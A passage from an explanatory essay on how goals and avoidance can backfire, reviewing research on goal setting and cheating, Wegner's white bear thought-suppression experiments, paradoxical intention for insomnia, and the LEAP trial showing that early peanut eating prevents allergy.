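A difference between men and women gives better support to the self-control explanation. Practice goals led men to complete 0.89 more practice exams and raised their average score by 1.8 points, but had no detectable effect on women's practice or scores. Other research suggests that men are more present-biased, and without goals the men in this course completed 7.9 practice exams to the women's 9.2. An extra practice exam seemed to help both sexes about equally, which counts against the alternative explanation that the women were already practising as much as was useful. The researchers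 used the model to interpret their results and did not set out to test it, so the self-control explanation remains a hypothesis.

### The average effect in 141 papers

*Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) combined 384 comparisons from 141 papers, with 16,523 participants. It included only randomised trials whose control group received the same treatment without the goal. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, researchers told the control group something like "do your best".

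On average, goals improved results by 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.41). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a goal did better than about 63% of people without one. Programmes that combine goals with other techniques can have larger effects. For physical activity, *The effectiveness of multi-component goal setting interventions* reports an average effect of 0.55, but such trials cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the goals.

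Epton and colleagues found an effect of 0.45 for difficult goals and 0.25 for both easy and moderate ones. Hardly any of the difficult goals were close to impossible, so the result does not support setting goals that people cannot reach. Effects were larger when people set goals in public, face to face or for a group, and smaller among university students than among schoolchildren or the general population. It made no difference whether people chose their own goals.

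Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed the main theory of goal setting, predicted that feedback and commitment would strengthen the effect of goals. The trials did not support this, though few tested it directly. Evidence about what makes goals work better is generally weaker than evidence for the average effect, because it comes from comparing different trials. Trials of public goals, for example, may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants.

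The average may be somewhat too high, because small trials tended to report larger effects, which often happens when unsuccessful small trials go unpublished. But the average was still 0.38 in trials with at least 35 people per group, so small trials do not explain the result. A more serious limitation is that nearly half of the comparisons used mental tasks such as mazes, and researchers measured results on average about two weeks after setting the goal. Over a whole semester, practice goals increased practice in the economics course by only 0.10 standard deviations.

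### Do goals make people cheat?

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that researchers have exaggerated the benefits of goals and largely ignored the harm. It compares goals to a prescription-strength medicine that needs careful dosing and supervision. One of its objections is that goals narrow attention. In an experiment it describes, Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph containing errors of grammar and content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students given the goal of correcting either grammar or content.

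Their other main objection is that goals encourage cheating. They give examples from companies, such as the unnecessary repairs at Sears garages after the firm set its staff a sales quota, but without similar garages that had no quota, nobody can tell how much of this the goal caused. An experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, provides better evidence. The researchers gave 154 undergraduates one minute in each of seven rounds to make words from seven letters. They told 57 to do their best and gave 44 the goal of making nine words per round, which only about a tenth of students in a pilot study had managed. The remaining 53 had the same goal and could earn $2 for each round in which they met it.

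The students then checked their work with a dictionary and recorded on a separate sheet whether they had made nine valid words in each round. Those who could earn money for meeting the goal paid themselves from an envelope of cash, while the others had each received a flat $10 at the start. All the students put their workbooks and answer sheets in different sealed boxes, so they had good reason to think nobody could catch a false claim. But each student had received a different set of letters in a final round, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without knowing whose they were.

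Among students told to do their best, 10.5% claimed at least once to have made nine words when they had not. The share was 22.7% among students with a goal and 30.2% among those with a goal and payment. False claims were most common when students had just missed nine. Students who had made eight valid words claimed nine in 15% of cases without a goal, 34% with a goal and 48% with a goal and payment. Students with goals overstated their results more often than they understated them, while the others made both errors about equally often, so carelessness does not explain the pattern.

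The goals did not clearly improve performance. Students averaged 5.5 valid words without a goal, 5.8 with one and 6.2 with payment, but chance could explain these differences. Schweitzer and colleagues think the one-minute limit may have hidden a benefit, since goals work partly by making people persist.

The evidence on cheating is also thin. The percentages correspond to 6, 10 and 16 students, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With a two-sided test, the difference between students with an unpaid goal and those with no goal would not have been significant at the usual level. The researchers also note that most students never cheated, and that goals may not make cheating much more common where others can see the results. They tested only goals set by someone else, and think that goals people choose for themselves could affect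 honesty differently.

Locke and Latham answered the critics in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009). The critics replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), repeating that goals can help and harm. The two sides were closer than these titles suggest. Locke and Latham had written about the pitfalls of goals in 2006, and the critics accepted that specific, challenging goals often improve performance. They disagreed about how common and serious the harm is.

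Later experiments have not settled that. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* reported that a series of high goals can lead to cheating by wearing down people's self-control. Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment, apparently this one, with 101 participants and did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour. But the participants were split among three kinds of goal, leaving only about 34 in each group. If the true rates of cheating were 10% and 30%, as in the word experiment, comparing two groups that small would miss the difference nearly half the time. A goal can probably lead some people to cheat when nobody is checking, but estimates of how many are still very rough.

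### From effort to outcome

A goal for practice can raise a score only through what the student does:

effect on the score = effect on practice × effect of practice on the score

In the economics course, the goals raised practice by 0.49 exams and scores by 0.74 points. If the extra practice explains the whole gain, each practice exam added about 1.5 points. That seems a lot, though the margin of error allows for much less. The researchers randomised the goals but not the amount of practice, so they could not directly measure how practice affected scores. The goals might also have raised scores by making students more engaged with the course in general. Clark and colleagues think this unlikely, since students with practice goals completed no more of the quizzes, surveys and other parts of the course.

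Across the trials in the meta-analysis, effects were smaller when the measured result was less closely related to the goal. The average effect was 0.37 when researchers measured what the goal was about. It was 0.18 when they measured something related, such as weight when the goal had been to resist certain foods. For results only marginally related to the goal, it was 0.10, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One would expect this if a goal mainly changes what people do, while the later result also depends on things they do not control.

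Yet Epton and colleagues found that goals about behaviour and goals about outcomes worked about equally well, which seems to conflict with this explanation. The kinds of outcome they counted may explain the conflict. The number of moves someone needs to solve a maze, for example, depends far more directly on that person's effort than a grade or a change in weight does. Research on sport agrees better with the results from the economics course. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*, a review of 27 studies, found that process goals, which concern how an athlete carries out a skill, improved performance the most. The reported effect of 1.36 standard deviations is so large that small studies may have inflated it.

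Students in the word experiment had limited control over how many words they found in a minute but complete control over what they reported. Without a goal, they made nine valid words in 12.0% of rounds and claimed to have done so in 13.5%. With an unpaid goal, they did so in 13.0% of rounds and claimed 17.7%, so most of the claimed improvement was false. With a paid goal, they did so in 24.3% and claimed 33.3%, so more than half of the claimed improvement was real.

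Clark and colleagues advise teachers to ask students to set goals for tasks the teachers believe are productive. Students can meet such goals by working, but whether the work improves their grades depends on the teacher's choice of task. If the practice exams had covered the wrong material, the same goals could have produced just as much extra practice without improving grades.

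## Trying not to have a thought, or trying to fall asleep

A student can meet a goal of five practice exams by doing them. Nobody can keep a thought out of mind or fall asleep that directly, so people tend to try by effort of will, which takes place in the same mind they want to change. Trying not to think of something is an avoidance target set on the outcome itself rather than on a proxy. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether it backfires.

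### The white bear experiments

According to one story, the young Dostoevsky challenged his brother not to think of a white bear, which puzzled the boy for a long while. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues turned the challenge into an experiment with 34 students. Each student sat alone and spoke whatever came to mind into a tape recorder during several five-minute periods. After a practice period, half the students, chosen at random, tried not to think of a white bear in one period and then tried to think of one in the next. The others did the two tasks in the opposite order. In both periods, students rang a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one, and the researchers counted the rings and the spoken mentions.

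A second experiment, with usable recordings from 49 students, repeated both orders and added a third group. Students in that group also suppressed the thought first, but the researchers told them to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. The table gives the average number of reported thoughts of a white bear in five minutes.

| | While trying not to think of it | While trying to think of it |
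|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, thinking of it first | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| Experiment 1, suppressing it first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Experiment 2, thinking of it first | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Experiment 2, suppressing it first | 9.2 | 34.1 |
| Experiment 2, suppressing it first with the red Volkswagen | 5.9 | 21.0 |

Students who were trying not to think of a bear still did so more than once a minute on average, usually when they had finished a sentence and fallen silent. But they thought of it much less than when they were trying to, so suppression partly worked while it lasted. In the first experiment, students who had begun by suppressing the thought later reported it about 35% more often than students who had tried to think of it from the start. Psychologists call this the rebound effect. These students also rang the bell increasingly often over the five minutes, while in every other period of that experiment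 the ringing slowed down.

Wegner and colleagues attributed the rebound to the way people distract themselves. A student who wants to avoid the bear thinks about the light switch, then the tape recorder, then lunch, and each becomes faintly associated with the bear as a distraction from it. When the student is allowed to think of bears again, many things in the room are reminders. Someone who always turns to a red Volkswagen forms only one such association, and students who used this distraction did report significantly fewer thoughts of a bear afterwards than those who had suppressed the thought without it.

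The evidence has some gaps. In the second experiment, the suppression-first group reported more than twice as many bears as the thinking-first group in both periods, so perhaps these students just rang the bell more readily. Wegner and colleagues replied that they did not spend longer talking about bears while suppressing. By that measure, though, the rebound was only marginally significant. The groups also tried to think of the bear at different times, one in its first five minutes and the other in its second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

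### One process that searches and another that checks

Wegner later proposed, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), that any attempt to control one's own state of mind starts two processes. The operating process is a conscious, effortful search for thoughts that fit the desired state, which for someone avoiding white bears means thoughts of anything else. The monitoring process checks for signs of failure, in this case thoughts of a bear, and restarts the search when it finds one. It runs automatically and takes little effort.

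Checking for a thought requires some readiness to recognise it, which keeps the mind sensitive to what the person wants to avoid. This does little harm as long as the operating process keeps supplying other things to think about. But if the person also has to remember a long number, that task takes attention away from the search for other thoughts, while the automatic check continues. With few distractions and a mind still primed for bears, the person is likely to think of the bear. Psychologists call such competing demands mental or cognitive load. In *When the Antidote is the Poison* (1997), Wegner lists stress, distraction and time pressure among them.

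The theory therefore predicts that people can suppress a thought while they keep trying and can give it their full attention. Under load, they should have the thought more often than if they had been trying to think it, which Wegner called an ironic effect. In either case, a rebound may follow once they stop trying.

The same reasoning applies to moods, since someone trying to be cheerful has to keep checking for gloom. In an experiment reported in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), people were asked to improve or worsen their mood while recalling a happy or sad event. They succeeded when they had nothing else to do. Those who were also rehearsing a nine-digit number reported that their mood had moved in the direction opposite to the one they intended.

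### During suppression and afterwards

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies to test these predictions, including only experiments that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the suppressors had the thought more often or it came to them more readily.

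| | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, under load | +0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression (rebound) | +0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

If the frequency of the thought follows a bell curve, the average person suppressing it without cognitive load had it less often than about 92% of the people concentrating on it. Under load, the average suppressor had it more often than about 63% of them. Wegner predicted this pattern, and it may explain why earlier meta-analyses, which did not separate out the studies with load, found no ironic effect during suppression.

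The result under load is less secure than the result without it. Few studies imposed a load, and they did so in very different ways, from memorising numbers to enduring pain. Most of them had no comparison group without load, so the meta-analysis compares different experiments. Wang and colleagues also noticed that studies finding the effect mostly used indirect measures, such as reaction times to related words. The one study that asked people under load to report their thoughts did not find it.

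The choice of comparison group also makes it hard to tell whether suppression backfires, because that group was trying to concentrate on the thought. Suppose that, under load, people think of a bear ten times when they aren't trying to control their thoughts, nine times when they try to suppress the thought, and only eight times when they try to concentrate on it, because load disrupts concentration too. This would count as an ironic effect because the suppressors had the thought more often than the concentrators, even though suppression slightly reduced it. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues confirm that load makes both suppressing and concentrating less successful. They deliberately left out studies whose control group could think freely, since nobody in such a group can fail ironically, but that is the comparison needed to test whether suppression backfires.

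The rebound is small and may not exist. Small studies reported larger effects, and the rebound was no longer statistically significant after correcting for this. Wang and colleagues warn that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. An earlier meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, also called *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), had found a small to moderate rebound that was no larger in people with a clinical diagnosis than in others. But Niczyporuk points out in the review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) that the effect was in the opposite direction in 18% of the cases in the 2001 analysis and 46% of those in the 2020 analysis.

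Niczyporuk also questions what the bell measures. One participant may ring it after briefly remembering the instructions, while another may not ring it after thinking about the bear's teeth. People may also think of the bear because they resent being told not to, or because it keeps coming to mind and they conclude that they must want to think about it. Purdon (2020) writes in *Thought Suppression* that psychologists have come to accept the ironic increase as fact, even though the findings are highly inconsistent and depend heavily on how researchers run the experiments.

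It is also unclear how long a rebound lasts. Wegner (2009) mentions cases where a suppressed thought kept returning for days, but Wang and colleagues write that experiments have generally followed people for no longer than the suppression itself, and that nobody knows what happens after the first ten minutes.

### Putts that go too far

Movement is useful for testing the theory because researchers can measure it without asking people what they were thinking. In *The Putt and the Pendulum* (1998), Wegner, Ansfield and Pilloff asked novice golfers to putt a ball onto a spot, and in one condition told them not to hit it past the spot. Golfers given that instruction overshot more when they also had to remember a six-digit number. People who tried to keep a hand-held pendulum from swinging in a particular direction made similar errors under mental or physical load. The errors were more common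 when people could watch what they were doing, which fits the idea that checking for the forbidden movement helps produce it.

Later researchers, including Woodman and Davis, who applied the theory to sport, mostly used anxiety as the load, since athletes who are afraid of missing have less attention to spare. But anxious players may simply be less accurate and so miss more often in every direction, including the forbidden one. In *Performance when anxious suffers specifically where least desired* (2015), Woodman, Barlow and Gorgulu therefore studied hockey penalties and dart throwing, and counted misses that landed in the area players had to avoid separately from other misses. As the title indicates, anxiety harmed performance specifically where the players least wanted to miss.

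Other putting experiments support a different explanation. *Implicit overcompensation* tested Wegner's theory against the hypothesis that a warning pushes people too far in the opposite direction, whether or not they are under load. In its first experiment, 48 people were warned not to leave the ball short, then putted under one of four kinds of load. Wegner's theory predicts more short putts under load, while the overcompensation hypothesis predicts long ones, and the results favoured the overcompensation hypothesis.

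An instruction to avoid an error backfires only when it produces that error. If a golfer hears "don't leave it short" and leaves the ball short, the instruction has backfired. A golfer who hits the ball three feet past the hole has obeyed the instruction and still missed. Both would have done better with an instruction that named where the ball should go. *A systematic review of ironic effects of motor task performance under pressure* (2023) identified just twenty-four studies from 25 years of research, too few for anyone to say yet with much confidence when a warning produces one error and when it produces the other.

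### Do people who suppress thoughts feel worse?

Many clinical psychologists regard thought suppression as harmful, partly because of the white bear experiments and partly because of a questionnaire based on them, the White Bear Suppression Inventory. People who score high on it report more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. This could easily be another case in which a precaution correlates with the harm it is meant to prevent, since people with more distressing thoughts have more reason to suppress them.

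The correlation is also hard to interpret because only some of the questionnaire's questions are about trying to avoid thoughts. The others are about having unwanted thoughts. Niczyporuk reviews studies that separated the two sets, and in most of them only the questions about having unwanted thoughts predicted symptoms. In a version about smoking, people who had tried and failed to quit reported more unwanted thoughts about cigarettes than people who had succeeded, but did not report trying harder to suppress them.

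*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) reports a randomised trial of thought suppression with 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before training, participants listed events they feared might happen to them, along with hopes and neutral events. For each event, they chose a cue word that reminded them of it and a word for one central detail. The researchers then assigned 61 people to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events.

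Participants trained over three days by video call. A cue appeared in red for four seconds, and they had to keep attending to it, recognise the event it stood for, and then stop any thought or image of that event from coming to mind. They did this 36 times for each of eight events. Other events on their lists, matched for vividness and similar qualities, received no training and served as a baseline.

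Right after the training, participants remembered fewer details of suppressed events than of baseline events, imagined them less vividly and felt less strongly about them. Suppressed thoughts showed no sign of a rebound. Six of the 61 people who had suppressed fears found those fears more vivid than before, but five found their baseline fears more vivid too. The fear group also improved more than the neutral group on a combined index of depression, anxiety, worry, mood and well-being, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Three months later, people in the fear group still reported less depression than before the training, but the two groups no longer differed on the combined index.

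Participants who began with the most anxiety improved the most. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern, but it should do the same in the neutral group. Mamat and Anderson checked that group and found that the link between initial anxiety and improvement was much weaker and not statistically significant.

### Why the two tasks may give different results

Mamat and Anderson's task comes from an older laboratory method called think/no-think. Participants learn pairs of words, such as "beach" and "africa", and later see the first word and are told either to recall its partner or to keep the partner out of mind. In a later test they remember the suppressed partners less well than words they were never asked about, even when they are paid for each correct answer. Niczyporuk reports that two meta-analyses confirmed a small to moderate effect in healthy people, and that the effect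 has not always replicated but has done so more consistently than the rebound.

In the white bear task, people are told which thought to avoid and have to remember it for several minutes. In the think/no-think task, they are told to stop whatever a cue would bring to mind, for a few seconds at a time, so they don't need to keep the thought in memory. Mamat and Anderson believe that this is closer to everyday life, where something reminds a person of a fear and the person tries not to think about it any further. White bear studies also mostly count thoughts as people report them, while think/no-think studies test how well people remember.

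Niczyporuk doubts that naming the thought is the whole explanation. People in white bear studies manage to suppress the bear for a while even though the instructions mention it, and people in think/no-think studies sometimes remember the forbidden word and still suppress it afterwards. In Mamat and Anderson's trial, participants had to recognise each feared event before they could stop imagining it. The rebound itself is also doubtful, so the two literatures may conflict less than they appear to.

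The trial does not show that suppression caused all the benefits. During the training, the fear group faced reminders of its fears hundreds of times, while the neutral group faced none. Some of the reduction in anxiety may have come from those reminders. Therapists deliberately expose anxious patients to what they fear, because avoiding it can keep them from learning that it is harmless. The forgetting is better evidence for suppression, since repeated reminders alone should normally strengthen a memory.

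Whether the training would help patients is also uncertain. Only 11 people in the fear group had scores suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder. They improved, but one of the meta-analyses of think/no-think studies found no significant forgetting across groups of people with clinical or milder symptoms. The trial is still strong evidence against the general claim that suppressing a frightening thought makes it worse.

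### Trying to fall asleep

Trying to fall asleep can keep a person awake, much as the theory of ironic processes describes. Falling asleep requires becoming less alert, but someone who is anxious to sleep keeps checking whether it is working. They always find that they are still awake, because only a person who is awake can check, and each failure adds to the worry about being tired tomorrow. *Supported Web-Based Guided Self-Help for Insomnia for Young People*, which describes a treatment programme, explains that such worries raise anxiety and arousal, which delay sleep.

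In an experiment by Ansfield, Wegner and Bowser (1996) that Wang and colleagues cite, people who tried to fall asleep as quickly as possible took longer than people without that aim. Woodman and Davis list the experiment among the demonstrations of ironic effects under mental load. The load may be important, because on Wegner's account someone with a quiet mind should be able to fall asleep on purpose. But for a person with insomnia, worry about not sleeping may itself be the load.

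Paradoxical intention, a treatment therapists developed in the 1970s, offers a way to test whether trying to sleep keeps people with insomnia awake, because it changes what they aim at. Patients lie in bed at night with the lights off and gently try to stay awake (Salim, Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues, 2024, *Paradoxical intention as a treatment for insomnia disorder*).

The usual explanation is that trying to stay awake removes the fear of failing to fall asleep. A patient who is still awake at one in the morning has succeeded and has nothing to worry about, so sleep may come. Wegner's theory suggests a second explanation. Someone trying to stay awake has to check for signs of sleepiness, and a tired person who keeps checking may become more aware of being sleepy. Better sleep after the treatment would fit both explanations.

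*Diagnosis and treatment of chronic insomnia*, a review from 2010, reports the following effects of paradoxical intention, in standard deviations:

| | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Time taken to fall asleep | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Total time asleep | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Time awake after first falling asleep | 0.81 |

The moderate improvement in falling asleep fits the idea that trying to sleep had been delaying it. The gain in total sleep is much less certain, so patients may fall asleep sooner without sleeping much longer. The largest figure, for waking during the night, needs the most caution because Salim and colleagues count that effect among the gaps in knowledge about the treatment.

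Even a clear benefit would not prove that the change of aim produced it. Patients in treatment also receive attention and advice, and an instruction to stay awake may reassure them that a wakeful night is not a disaster. People tend to seek help when their sleep is at its worst, so many would improve somewhat without any treatment. A convincing test would compare patients who try to stay awake with similar patients who get the same attention and reassurance but are not told to stay awake.

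The existing trials are also old. Salim and colleagues write that nobody had studied the treatment for several decades, during which the diagnostic criteria for insomnia changed. They planned a pilot trial to examine whether the treatment works and how it might work. If the usual explanation is right, patients should become less anxious about sleeping before their sleep improves, and those whose anxiety does not change should benefit little.

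## Avoiding peanuts to prevent peanut allergy

Around 2000, medical authorities in Britain and the United States advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergy until they were three. A randomised trial later found that high-risk infants who avoided peanuts were about five times as likely to develop a peanut allergy as those who ate them regularly. Avoidance affected the child's immune system whatever the parents were thinking, so the effect did not depend on the kind of mental monitoring that may keep an anxious person awake.

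### Why doctors recommended avoidance

Peanut allergy develops in two steps. First the immune system becomes sensitised, meaning it makes antibodies called immunoglobulin E (IgE) against peanut protein. Then, in some sensitised people, contact with peanut causes a reaction, ranging from an itchy rash to anaphylaxis, a whole-body reaction that can kill. Doctors test for sensitisation by pricking the skin with peanut extract and measuring the bump it raises.

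Sensitisation requires contact with the food, so keeping infants away from peanuts seemed a sensible way to prevent it. In 1998 the Committee on Toxicity, a group of scientists, recommended this to the British government for infants with a parent, brother or sister who had eczema, asthma, hay fever or a similar condition. It also said that mothers in these families might wish to avoid peanuts while pregnant or breastfeeding. In its report, *Peanut Allergy*, the committee called the advice precautionary. The evidence about mothers' diets was inconclusive, but the allergy seemed to be increasing and reactions could be fatal. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000, according to EBSCO's *Consumption of Peanut Products During Infancy May Reduce the Incidence of Peanut*.

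The committee knew that some people react the first time they knowingly eat peanuts, so earlier contact that nobody noticed must have sensitised them. It said damaged skin might be an important route for sensitisation, though it thought creams made with refined peanut oil were unlikely to sensitise anyone. It also accepted that infants might be exposed to peanut on other people's hands. But its advice on preventing the allergy dealt only with what mothers and children ate.

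In 2007 a House of Lords committee called for the British advice to end immediately and suggested that avoiding peanuts could be contributing to the rise in peanut allergy, Kmietowicz reported in *Advice to pregnant women to avoid eating peanuts should be withdrawn*. The British scientists reviewed the evidence again and decided that it was too uncertain to support firm advice either way, according to the Food Standards Agency, the national food regulator. The American academy dropped its recommendation in 2008. Peanut allergy had become more common, and studies had found that removing allergenic foods from the diet did not prevent allergies. Many American parents followed the old advice anyway, National Geographic reported.

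### Skin contact and eating

Most researchers now favour the dual-exposure hypothesis as the explanation. Skin contact with peanut, especially where eczema has damaged the skin, tends to sensitise an infant, while eating peanut early tends to build tolerance. If the rest of the family eats peanuts, the protein gets onto hands and into household dust, so keeping peanut out of a baby's food removes the protective exposure but not the harmful one.

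Du Toit, Katz and colleagues (2008), in *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence*, collected the evidence for both parts. Infants with eczema whose parents had used skin preparations containing peanut oil had 6.8 times the odds of peanut allergy. During their first year, infants with peanut allergy had ten times as much peanut in their surroundings as other allergy-prone infants. In mice, a single dose by mouth prevented later sensitisation. Similarly, nickel often causes an allergy in people with pierced ears, but those who had worn dental braces containing nickel before the piercing were less likely to develop it.

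Avoidance could also backfire because of the dose. An earlier report for the Food Standards Agency pointed out that, in animals, high doses of a food can lead to tolerance and low doses to sensitisation. Peanut is very hard to avoid completely, so parents who cut out the obvious sources may only be replacing a high dose with a low one. If babies respond as animals do, a baby who eats tiny amounts of peanut could be more likely to develop an allergy than one who eats a lot, even if none of it touches the baby's skin.

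### Jewish children in Britain and Israel

Du Toit and colleagues had noticed that Israeli parents often give babies Bamba, a snack made from peanut butter and puffed maize. They used questionnaires covering about 8,600 schoolchildren to compare Jewish children in Britain and Israel, who have similar ancestry. Peanut allergy affected 1.85% of the children in Britain and 0.17% in Israel. In a separate survey of infants, 69% of the Israelis and 10% of the British were eating peanut by nine months.

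This fits the idea that eating peanut early protects children, but other differences between the countries could have produced the gap in allergy rates. Eczema, for example, affected 15.7% of the British children and 2.7% of the Israeli children. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other allergic conditions, the British risk fell from about eleven times the Israeli risk to about six times. They asked about diet in one group of children and allergy in another, so they could not check whether children who ate peanut early were less likely to develop the allergy.

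Allergy to tree nuts, such as hazelnuts and almonds, is harder to explain. It was about fifteen times as common in Britain as in Israel, although infants in both countries started eating tree nuts at similar ages. Du Toit and colleagues suggest that eating peanuts may also build tolerance to tree nuts, because some of their proteins are similar. It is also possible that some unknown difference between the countries protects Israeli children from both allergies.

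Fear of the allergy could also explain why British babies ate so little peanut. Parents who know allergic children have a reason to keep peanuts from their own, so a country with more peanut allergy may have more avoidance even if avoidance does not cause the allergy. The researchers wrote that only randomised trials could settle the question, and that official advice should not change until then.

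### What happened when researchers assigned the diets

*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial, which was called Learning Early about Peanut Allergy, or LEAP. The researchers enrolled 640 British infants aged between 4 and 11 months, all with severe eczema, egg allergy or both. They excluded another 76 who, judging by skin tests, were probably already allergic to peanut.

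They then randomly assigned each infant to avoid peanut or to eat it until the age of five. The second group ate at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, usually as Bamba, spread over three or more meals. At five, nearly all the children ate peanut under medical supervision to see whether they reacted.

| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five: avoided peanut | Allergic at five: ate peanut | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
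|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bump (530 children) | 13.7% | 1.9% | 11.8 points | 86% |
| Small bump (98 children) | 35.3% | 10.6% | 24.7 points | 70% |
| All children | 17.2% | 3.2% | 14.0 points | 81% |

The combined figures come from *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*. The two kinds of reduction answer different questions:

absolute reduction = 17.2% − 3.2% = 14.0 percentage points

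relative reduction = 14.0 / 17.2 = 81%

The absolute reduction of 14 percentage points means that eating peanut prevented about one case of allergy for every seven infants (1/0.14 ≈ 7). The relative reduction was smaller for children who already showed some sensitisation, but their risk was so high that eating peanut prevented one case for every four of them.

These figures count every child in their assigned group, whatever they ate. Seven infants in the eating group reacted to their first test meal and never started the diet, and nine others stopped later, mostly because of allergic symptoms. Ten of these 16 children were allergic at age five, and they made up nearly all the allergic children in that group. The researchers found similar results when they compared only the children who kept to their assigned diets. That comparison is less trustworthy on its own, because children who become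 allergic cannot keep eating peanut, and leaving them out makes the diet look better than it is.

Parents knew which group their child was in because there was no placebo for Bamba. This could have affected how they fed or looked after their children in other ways, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in reactions to a supervised meal. The National Peanut Board, an American industry group, helped fund the trial, though no maker of peanut products took part in designing it or analysing the results.

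LEAP supports the part of the dual-exposure hypothesis about eating more directly than the part about skin. Some infants were already sensitised although they had never eaten peanut, so something other than eating it must have sensitised them. At age five, dust from the avoidance group's beds contained 4.1 micrograms of peanut per gram, so avoiding peanut in food had not removed it from the home. Dust from the eating group's beds contained about 22 times as much, yet those children had far less allergy. But the researchers did not assign anyone to more or less skin contact, and they fed all the eaters large amounts, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the route of exposure from the effect of the dose.

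### Did the protection last?

Older children with an established allergy can sometimes learn to tolerate peanut by eating gradually larger amounts, but most lose that tolerance within months of stopping. To find out whether the benefit in LEAP was equally temporary, Du Toit, Sayre and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Avoidance on Peanut Allergy after Early Peanut Consumption*, followed both groups through a year of avoiding peanut. NIH's *Introducing peanut in infancy prevents peanut allergy into adolescence* (2024) reports that most of the children who had eaten peanut early were still protected at age six.

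After that, the children could eat as much or as little peanut as they liked, though doctors told the allergic ones to keep avoiding it. *Follow-up to Adolescence after Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* (2024) reports the results of testing 497 of them again at age 12 or older. Peanut allergy affected 15.4% of the original avoidance group (38 of 246) and 4.4% of the original eating group (11 of 251), a relative reduction of 71%. Many in both groups had gone for long periods without peanut. About a fifth of the original children did not take part, but their absence would not easily explain such a large difference.

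### Did the official advice cause the rise in peanut allergy?

LEAP shows that avoiding peanut raises the risk of allergy in infants like these, compared with eating it regularly. The trial had no group whose parents received no instructions, so it does not directly measure what would have happened without the advice. The effect of the advice depends on how much peanut the infants would otherwise have eaten. It greatly raised the risk for an infant who avoided peanut because of it and would otherwise have eaten Bamba three times a week, but made no difference for one who would not have eaten peanut anyway.

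Few British infants seem to have been eating peanut before the advice, so the advice probably didn't prevent much early peanut eating. The Committee on Toxicity's report includes a dietary survey from 1986, in which only 3.4% of infants aged 6 to 12 months ate peanut products. If the same share of high-risk infants was eating them regularly in 1998, the advice stopped every one, and LEAP's 14-point difference applied to them, peanut allergy among high-risk infants would have risen by about half a percentage point (3.4% of 14). This estimate is very rough, because a dietary survey misses some occasional eaters and feeding habits may have changed by 1998. Another survey, from 1992–93, found that about 15% of children aged one and a half to four and a half ate peanut, and stopping at that age may also have done some harm.

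The timing also counts against blaming the advice for the whole rise, because sensitisation to peanut had tripled before the committee published anything. The Food Standards Agency's *An Investigation into Trends of Peanut Allergy Incidence* (2006) compared children born on the Isle of Wight in different years. It found that 1.1% of those born in 1989 were sensitised, compared with 3.3% of those born between 1994 and 1996 and 2.0% of those born in 2001–02, after the advice. The researchers considered the later fall weak evidence that the advice had helped, but found no significant change in peanut allergy itself between the last two groups.

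In the comparison with Israel, British pupils aged 12 to 18 were about five times as likely to have peanut allergy as Israelis of the same age (1.03% against 0.19%). British babies' diets may have contributed to that difference, but the 1998 advice cannot have, because these pupils were already over three when it appeared.

It is also unclear how many families followed the advice. Hourihane, Aiken and colleagues (2007), in *The impact of government advice to pregnant mothers regarding peanut avoidance*, studied some of the first children conceived after the advice was issued. Of 957 mothers, 61% remembered hearing the advice, but only 36 had stopped eating peanuts during pregnancy because of it. On the Isle of Wight, by contrast, nearly half the mothers reported avoiding peanuts completely while pregnant. Hourihane and colleagues found peanut allergy in 1.8% of the children, the highest rate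 recorded at the time, but could not tell whether the advice had raised or lowered it. LEAP did not test the advice on mothers' diets, only what infants ate.

In the United States, the share of children whose families reported a peanut allergy rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008. The American advice to avoid peanuts came during this period, so it could have contributed to the rise. Greater awareness may also have led more families to report an allergy.

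The rise in allergy encouraged avoidance, since it was one of the British committee's reasons for giving the advice. In interviews with mothers, the Isle of Wight researchers also found that experience of allergic conditions influenced decisions to avoid peanuts. The children of mothers with this experience would have been at higher risk on any diet, so avoidance and allergy would be correlated even if avoidance were harmless.

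LEAP shows that avoiding peanuts can do harm, so allergy and avoidance may each increase the other. As allergy becomes more common, more parents fear peanuts and keep them away from their babies, and some of those babies become allergic as a result. This would be a case of reflexivity, in which believing in a danger increases it. But nobody has measured how much this added to the national rise in peanut allergy, and something else must have started the rise.

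### Peanut allergy since the advice changed

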